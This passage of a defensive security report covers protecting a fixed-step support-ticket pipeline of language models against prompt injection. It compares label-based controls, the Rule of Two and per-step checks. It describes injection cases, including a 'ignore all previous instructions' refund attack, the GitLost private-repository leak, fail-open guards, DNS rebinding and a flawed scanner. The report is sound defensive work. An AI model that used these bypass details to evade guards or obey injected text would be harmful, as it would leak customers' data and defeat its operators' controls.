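| CaMeL, GPT-4o mini | 30% | 0% |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o mini | 64% | 0.8% |
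| No defence, GPT-4o | 84% | 152 attacks |
| FIDES with policy checks, GPT-4o | 50% | 0 attacks |

The first three rows come from Wen and colleagues. The completion rates in the last two are simple averages of the four settings tested by Costa and colleagues. Their tests used a different model and fewer kinds of defence, so FIDES can't be ranked against the other two systems. FIDES lost a considerable 34 percentage points, but a better model reduced the loss. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

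### Trust levels in GitHub's workflow engine

GitHub has built information-flow control into GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on the GitHub Actions workflow engine. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how the system assigns an integrity level to each issue, comment and pull request. Merged code ranks highest, followed by items from owners, members and collaborators, then items from contributors, then everything else. Maintainers set a minimum level, and a gateway removes anything lower before the agent sees it. FIDES, by contrast, lets an agent read untrusted data and then restricts its actions.

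The engine also limits what the agent can send out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes a read-only agent that requests changes and a separate process that has the permissions to make them, within configured limits. The agent runs in a container with restricted network access, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026).

On public repositories, the default minimum admits only owners, members, collaborators and other approved sources, so it would have hidden the issues that strangers used against Google's triage agents. But triage agents are meant to read strangers' issues, and GitHub's *Example* recommends a lower minimum for triage that also admits contributors. This setting would still hide a bug report from a user who has never contributed, because GitHub ranks people with no association with the project below contributors. Maintainers can let such an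 issue through with a label or, if they enable the feature, a thumbs-up, but someone has to read each issue first.

The levels depend mainly on who posted an item, even if someone else influenced its text. GitHub's own bots, including Copilot, count as approved. If one of them quotes a stranger's issue in a comment, the comment could receive a higher level than the issue, much as text gained authority through adk-bot. Everything in a private repository also counts as approved, including a customer's email that a program has copied into an issue.

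GitHub Next says that the engine tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop it from leaking to another repository. Its filter for steps that run before the agent also doesn't apply the list of blocked users. Despite these gaps, this working product is the closest of these systems to an unattended pipeline. None of these systems was designed to carry labels through a message broker.

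### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two simpler rules depend only on what an agent can do, so they don't require tracking labels. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three completely, because they can't rely on a filter that catches 95% of attacks.

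Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. Microsoft follows the same reasoning in advising that GitHub workflows keep untrusted input, secrets and outside actions apart.

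The ticket pipeline breaks both rules because it reads tickets, opens customer records and sends mail. Yet it could pass a literal reading of the Rule of Two. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, and each model step starts with one. Steps 3 and 4 have A and B but no tools, and step 5 has C but no model, so each step complies on its own. However, the draft carries the ticket's influence from one step to the next. Meta says the rule is meant to break the path from A through B to C, so a company should apply it to everything connected by shared state.

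Applying the rule to the whole pipeline leaves the company with unattractive choices. It can't read tickets without A, and without B it can send only general advice. Restricting C means an employee must approve every reply, and Meta admits that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective in background processes.

Reader lists let a pipeline automatically send customers their own order history, which neither rule allows. That history is private data, but sending it to the customer it belongs to isn't a leak. A label can record whose data it is, so the pipeline can answer a verified customer and hold everything else. The simple rules are still useful for a first review because a developer can apply them in a minute without labeling any data.

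### Objections and replies

Critics of information-flow control have long complained that labels spread until the system permits almost nothing, and the FIDES experiments support them. When Costa and colleagues added policy checks to an ordinary agent, its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%. Hiding untrusted text in variables raised the rate to 48%, still only about half the original.

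Labels that restrict untrusted data should block less useful work in a pipeline with fixed steps than in an agent that chooses its own. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same tool calls and final response would solve it whatever the data contains. About 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks were not data-independent, and some of the banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file. The ticket pipeline always runs the same sequence of steps, even though its reply varies with the data, so labels can restrict the contents without stopping the job. No experiment has yet measured how much work labels would block in such a pipeline.

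Someone also has to choose the labels and write the policies. Costa and colleagues point out that an email's sender and recipients may not be its only legitimate readers, because people share messages more widely. A commercial policy engine can evaluate rules, but a company still has to decide on them. GitHub reduces the work by reusing relationships it already records, and a support system could similarly start with verified logins and the customer number on each order. Letting a detector upgrade text that looks safe would save labour, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the detector, and adaptive attackers beat most detectors.

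An answer can be wrong even when its labels are correct. An email that FIDES summarises can contain an instruction to return an empty summary, and the policy may let the result through. In the ticket pipeline, the draft may still repeat a false claim that a refund was approved, but the claim can't trigger a refund if refunds depend on a field that only staff can set.

In workflow identity hijacking, a stranger simply asks for private data. A trust label may not help if the workflow's purpose is to answer whoever writes in. A reader list would stop the reply because the stranger isn't on the list for that data, but only if the worker knows who will receive the answer.

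## Checks that products and standards place at each step

A company that can't redesign its pipeline can still add checks to it, and both vendors and government agencies have published advice on where to put them. Product documentation explains how a control should work, but outsiders have tested few of these controls. In the support-ticket pipeline, a company could place checks at these points:

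| Point in the pipeline | Possible check | What a pass establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing to the queue | Only the intake program may send messages | A permitted program sent the message | That program also queues hostile tickets |
| Receiving the message | Signature and expected fields | Nobody without the key changed the signed fields | The ticket behind the message is hostile |
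| Identifying the customer | Verified address, limit on tickets per customer | Who is responsible, and how many tickets they sent | The attacker is a real customer |
| Before a model call | Cleaning and detection | The text doesn't resemble known attacks | The attack uses new wording |
| After a model call | Format of the output | The fields have permitted types and lengths | A valid field contains a false claim |
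| Saving the result | Which step may write which field | Which step wrote the text | The text carries a stranger's influence |
| Sending the reply | Authorisation for this recipient and content | The company's rules allow the action | The rules allow too much |
| Approval | An employee reads the draft | A person accepted this text | The person was in a hurry |
| Network | List of permitted destinations | The worker contacted only listed services | Data leaves through a listed service |
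| Logging | Record of inputs, decisions and actions | What happened | Nobody looks until later |
| Quarantine | Separate storage for rejected tickets | The ticket won't run again by itself | Someone sends it back with the others |

### The message on the queue

An SQS worker can first compare the *SenderId* with the intake program's identity. A message signature adds protection if someone becomes able to write to the broker or alter messages there.

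The package daycry/jobs, a job queue for the CodeIgniter web framework, signs messages with HMAC-SHA256. The sending program computes a short code from the message and a secret key it shares with the worker. The worker repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching code. The signature matters because, as daycry/jobs' *Security Model* explains, each message names a handler (the piece of code the worker should run) and supplies its arguments. Without the signature check, an attacker could forge a message that runs the handler for shell commands.

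The signature covers the handler, its arguments, the queue, the retry limit and several identifiers. It leaves out the number of attempts so far and the scheduled time, because both change whenever the queue retries a job. Someone with write access to the broker could probably reset the count and give a message more retries than its sender intended. They could also put an old message back on the queue, and its signature would still be valid. The package offers an optional idempotency key that lets the worker recognise such duplicates.

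If the application has no key, verification accepts every message. The package reduces this risk by falling back on the application's general encryption key, but explicitly setting an empty key turns signing off. The company can check whether messages are being verified by sending an unsigned test message and seeing whether the worker rejects it.

The owner can also list the handlers that each queue may run. A queue missing from that list may run any handler. According to the documentation, an empty entry also imposes no restriction, but the code printed above that statement would reject every handler, so this case needs a test too.

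A valid signature proves only that a holder of the key produced the message and that nobody without the key has changed the signed fields. The intake program signs the message for a hostile ticket as it signs any other. In the ticket pipeline, the signature doesn't cover the ticket's text because the message contains only a ticket number. If the intake program added a hash of the text to the signed message, the worker could detect later edits by the customer, but text that was hostile from the start would still match its hash.

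A schema, which defines the fields a message must have and their types, has the same limit. If the schema permits only an integer ticket number and a time, an attacker can't include a serialized object of the kind that LangChain and LangGraph loaded unsafely. But if a field holds free text, an instruction to the model passes the schema check just as a complaint about a late parcel does.

### Who wrote the ticket, and how often

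A worker can't limit how many tickets one customer sends unless it knows which customer sent each one. Arcjet's *Agent guards* describes limits per user, per tool or per tenant (an organisation whose data the application keeps separate), including for work that never arrives over HTTP. The developer's code has to tell Arcjet which user or service is responsible (the actor), and Arcjet doesn't verify this. The code has to take the actor from authenticated state on the server, never from a model's output.

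For the ticket pipeline, the obvious actor is the customer number that the intake program saved after checking the login or email address. If the developer used the *SenderId* instead, all customers would share one allowance, and a single attacker could use it up. If the developer used an unverified email address, an attacker could get a new allowance for every ticket by inventing a new sender.

Ordinary web defences can enforce some limits earlier. For example, a limit on web form submissions stops a flood of tickets before the company stores them, queues them and pays for a model to process them. Arcjet and other vendors tend to play this down. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), for instance, calls perimeter security "blind to how your agent behaves internally", which is mostly true inside the worker.

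The vendors' advice supports using both. Arcjet says most applications combine its request checks with its guards, and Saboo and Dong propose a gateway in front of the model and the database. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says companies deploying agents can use established controls such as sandboxes, least-privilege access and monitoring.

### The text before the model reads it

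GitHub Agentic Workflows cleans the text of an issue or comment before giving it to the agent. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it removes control characters, replaces links to unapproved sites, cuts off text beyond 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines, and converts HTML tags to parentheses. The conversion removes formatting tricks but keeps the words, so an instruction hidden in an HTML comment still reaches the model in parentheses.

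A detector can then look for injections. Detectors make mistakes, so the pipeline's response to a flag matters. Arcjet rules can combine a detector's finding with other facts, for example to block a destructive tool only when the message that started the job looks like an injection. The ticket pipeline could summarise a flagged ticket for staff but not send an automatic reply, so that a false alarm would delay the answer without losing the ticket.

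Google's Workspace Studio, a tool for automated workflows, uses several classifiers. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, says that one of its checks, called self-reflection, monitors the prompt, context and output for signs that outside content has diverted the workflow from its task. If the check finds any, Studio stops the workflow. Quinney gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

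Saboo and Dong's example gateway relies partly on a list of suspicious phrases, but the list misses the attack that opens their own guide. That attack tells the model to ignore "all previous instructions" and asks for a $10,000 refund. The list has the same command without the word "all", and the amount only as "10,000.00". As printed, the code would pass the message to the model.

This illustrates a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, advised developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to be wary of blocking known bad phrases and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

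### What the model returns and what the job saves

Ordinary code can check a model's output before anything else uses it. For the summary in step 3, it could enforce a maximum length and reject unexpected fields, including the key that made LangChain wrongly treat data as a saved object. These checks can't establish whether the summary is true. For the draft in step 4, the code could reject links to other sites and a first word such as "/refund" that might start another workflow.

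Step 5 saves text that later jobs will read. The software security organisation OWASP covers this danger in its top ten risks for agentic applications, published on 9 December 2025 according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* notes that agents reuse state and memory across sessions, roles and tenants. The list helps name the problem, but a developer still has to decide what each step may write.

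Saboo and Dong suggest that every agent sign its database writes. Each agent has its own key, kept in special hardware, and the database checks the signature before accepting a row. A background job also rechecks old rows. If someone changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the recheck fails because the signature no longer matches.

The signature records which agent wrote the row, which a shared database account can't do. A later step could use that record to trust an employee's notes but not a model's, though the company would have to write this rule itself because a signature doesn't include a trust label. The signature doesn't help if a ticket tricks the agent into requesting $10,000, because the agent will sign that request too.

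### Permission to send the reply

Just before step 5 sends the reply, the worker can check whether the message is allowed to go to its recipient. With Arcjet, the worker calls a function named *guard* and passes it a label for the action, such as *email.sent*, the actor, and the values that the company's policy needs. Each value has a declared type, such as string, integer or true-or-false. Arcjet evaluates the policy and returns ALLOW or DENY, and the worker sends the email only if the result is ALLOW.

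A policy for the ticket pipeline could require the recipient to match the address on the customer's record. The worker should read both values from the database, because the policy cannot detect a false input. The policy language has no access to the network, the clock or random numbers, so the same inputs always produce the same decision, even when the broker redelivers a ticket.

Typed values also prevent a mistake in Saboo and Dong's gateway. To keep a refund within the price of the order, the gateway searches the database command for the characters "149.00". A command to refund $9,149.00 also contains those characters, so the gateway would allow it. A policy that receives the refund and the order total as numbers can compare them.

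A guard protects only the actions that a developer routes through it. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* states that the company's adapter for OpenAI's agent toolkit doesn't cover shell tools, agents used as tools, or several other kinds of tool. Arcjet's *Agent guard framework integrations* describes LangChain hooks that record calls but can't deny them. If the label in the code doesn't match a published policy, Arcjet evaluates no policy and reports the status NOT_CONFIGURED. A typo in the label could therefore leave the guard checking nothing, much as Gemini CLI ignored an allowlist because the setting had an old name.

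New rules start in dry-run mode, in which Arcjet records what it would have denied but lets the action go ahead. This is a sensible way to find false alarms among real tickets, but the rule blocks no attacks until someone sets it live. Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference* recommends a separate test to prove that a live denial prevents the action.

The timing of the check also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario close to the ticket pipeline. An agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts relies on permissions that the system checked once at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the cached permissions to manage accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.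 The agencies say such sensitive functions should require verification for each request.

In a queue, hours may pass between the first check and the action. A workflow engine makes this worse if it records the permission check as a completed step, because a job that resumes days later will reuse the old ALLOW even if the customer has since closed the account. The worker should check permission in the same step that sends the mail, so that every retry repeats the check. It can still reuse a detector's saved verdict as long as the text hasn't changed.

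David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, a worker in the ticket pipeline can access only that customer's record while it handles their ticket.

Workspace Studio limits access more coarsely. Quinney explains that each flow gets its own identity with a small part of its owner's permissions, so a flow that sends email can't open files in Google Drive. A successful injection could still reach the owner's whole mailbox, and a support mailbox contains every customer's correspondence. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), the restricted identity applied only to newly created flows when it launched in August. Older flows, which are the most likely to have excessive access,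 don't have it yet.

### A separate job that makes the changes

GitHub acknowledges that everything in an ordinary GitHub workflow runs in the same trust domain. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the read-only agent writes its requests for changes to a file. After the agent finishes, another job inspects the file, and separate jobs with narrow permissions carry out the requests that pass.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that, depending on the configuration, the system may publish text or even merge code without human review.

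The inspector is also a model. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that it looks for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and that any positive finding blocks the changes. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so wording that worked on the agent may also work on the inspector, though the inspector has different instructions. Owners can choose another engine, add their own scanners or turn the inspection off.

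One example scanner in GitHub's documentation would not work as printed. It runs Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe", and passes the output if the model's answer contains "safe", which "unsafe" also does. Anyone who copied the example would have a scanner that passes everything Llama Guard labels unsafe, and the logs would show every run as successful.

In a July 2026 test, Noma extracted private data from the system with an attack it called GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue. An issue in a public repository led the agent to read a private repository and post its contents in a public comment. Both repositories belonged to the same organisation, according to *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking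 Private Repos*.

Separating permissions didn't prevent this, because the agent never needed to write anything itself. It read what its access allowed and then requested a comment, which was a permitted output. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says that this layer can't make up for wrongly assigned permissions, and GitHub Next had acknowledged that the engine didn't yet stop private data from leaking between repositories.

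Accounts differ on who was at fault. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports Noma's view that no code fix is possible and adds that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw. Both can be right, because the owner controls the agent's read access and the product let an unsafe combination run. GitHub Next describes a setting that limits the agent to named repositories or to public ones only. Either limit would have stopped the agent from reading the private repository.

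The ticket pipeline already keeps its models away from the mail credentials, because steps 3 and 4 return only text. GitLost suggests that the company should be as careful about what those models read. If step 2 loads a second customer's record by mistake, a separate mail worker with narrow permissions will still send that customer's details out.

### When a check can't run

A check that depends on another company's servers will sometimes be unavailable. When that happens, a check that fails open lets the action go ahead, and one that fails closed stops it.

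Arcjet's direct *guard* call fails open. After a network error or a timeout (two seconds by default), it returns ALLOW together with an error. Arcjet warns that "an ALLOW is not proof the rules ran" and provides a function that reports whether the call failed open. Its integrations for agent frameworks fail closed unless the developer changes the setting. A queue worker that runs fixed steps without a framework is likely to use the direct call, so its developer has to remember to check whether the call failed open.

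Arcjet's documentation seems to contradict itself about what happens when an input is missing. *Agent guards* says that a live rule fails closed, while the testing reference lists incomplete policies among the errors that make a direct call return ALLOW. The safest course is to omit an input on purpose and see whether the email goes out. The reference also says that Arcjet rejects requests over 1 MiB and that the call then fails open. The software trims oversized metadata to avoid this, but a developer who passes whole ticket bodies as inputs should test a very large one, because an attacker might be able to bypass the check with a long ticket.

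In a queue, failing closed during a short guard outage could mix ordinary complaints with any hostile tickets already in the dead-letter queue, which makes a safe redrive harder. If every attempt ends in an error while the guard is down, and SQS allows five deliveries at 30-second intervals, a legitimate ticket uses up its attempts and is ready for the dead-letter queue after about two and a half minutes.

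The worker can avoid this by distinguishing a denial from an outage. Arcjet's sample code raises the same "Action blocked" error for both. That is fine in a web application, where the request fails, but in a queue worker the error makes the broker retry a ticket that the policy has already denied. The worker should move a denied ticket to a separate quarantine, much as daycry/jobs abandons a message with a bad signature instead of retrying it. During an outage, the worker should stop fetching messages so that they wait in the queue without using up their attempts.

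Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends failing closed for safety and failing open for the user's experience. The case for failing open is weak in an unattended pipeline, because nobody is watching a screen and most customers won't notice if a reply takes an extra hour. The company can also choose separately for each step. Summarising a ticket while the guard is down does little harm if the summary isn't passed on, but sending the reply should wait until the guard is working again. GitHub fails closed, applying none of the agent's changes if its threat detection breaks down.

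### Approval by an employee

When Workspace Studio launched, it could draft an email but not send one. Google added sending in August 2026, along with a setting that lets administrators require the flow's owner to approve any step that shares data outside the company. The owner sees the request on an approvals page.

Approval suits the ticket pipeline best when it is required only for exceptional replies. If the company sends 1,000 replies a day and an employee spends one minute on each, approval takes almost 17 hours of work a day. Studio's data loss prevention (DLP) rules are more selective. They allow an action, block it or ask for confirmation, depending on the data a flow used and who will see the output. A similar rule could release a reply that contains only an order's delivery date and hold one that mentions a refund. Google offers the DLP rules only in certain editions, so a small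 company on a Business plan would have just the general setting.

O'Donnell, an engineer at the workflow company Tines, recommends in *Navigating AI risks* that a person approve each email whenever the model that writes it also has access to sensitive data. The ticket pipeline meets that condition. But a tired employee who has approved 400 good drafts is likely to approve the next one even if it is bad, and "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" is one of OWASP's ten entries.

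### Network limits and logs

If a model step can run code or make web requests, a network limit can stop it from sending data to an attacker's server. GitHub Agentic Workflows routes the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. Saboo and Dong run model-written code in a sandbox with no network access and stop it after five seconds.

Lists of forbidden destinations are harder to get right. When a job in daycry/jobs makes a web request, the package looks up the destination's address and rejects it if it is private, because it might belong to the company's internal systems. The program that makes the request then looks up the address again, so a hostile name server can give a public address the first time and a private one the second, a trick called DNS rebinding. The package's documentation says that it doesn't fully prevent this and suggests a proxy with a list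 of permitted destinations.

The ticket worker needs to reach only the database, the model service and the mail service, so its list of allowed destinations can be very short. An attacker could still send data out through the mail service by putting it in the reply. The list mainly helps if an attacker can run code in the worker, for example through an unsafe checkpoint.

Logs are needed once the other checks have failed, but they can look normal during an attack, as they do in workflow identity hijacking. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker misuses an agent that approves purchases, and the records show only the agent's own trusted identity. Workspace Studio logs the flow and the user whose authority it used, but that user is the flow's owner, not the stranger who sent the email. The ticket worker should log the customer, the ticket number,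 a fingerprint of the text, the delivery count and the guard's decision. Arcjet can supply part of this, since it records the inputs and policy version behind each decision and accepts an identifier that links related calls.

David C suggests logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and watching for failed calls because they may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Full logs also create risks. They contain customers' data and the attacker's text, and a model that later reads them to diagnose faults could follow instructions in that text.

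If staff do notice an attack, they need a quick way to stop the work. The Australian Signals Directorate's July guidance (2026) mentions mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. Studio has a dashboard where administrators can suspend all flows or withdraw one permission from a single flow. Stopping a queue's workers is just as simple, and waiting tickets stay on the queue until the workers restart or the queue's retention period runs out.

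### Official advice on what to automate

The official guidance is more cautious than the product pages. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and he wants developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. He adds that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Aikido summarises OWASP's principle of "least agency" as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

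The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would let the ticket pipeline sort tickets but not open customers' accounts and answer by itself. O'Donnell, writing from a vendor's perspective, similarly classes an agent that sorts tickets or suggests where to send them as low-impact, because a successful injection would only misroute tickets.

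The guidance seems relevant to the company's pipeline, because one of the agencies' scenarios is a system that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. But the guidance describes systems that make their own plans, and the pipeline's five steps never change. The company could reasonably argue that steps 3 and 4 aren't really agentic, because their models can't choose a tool.
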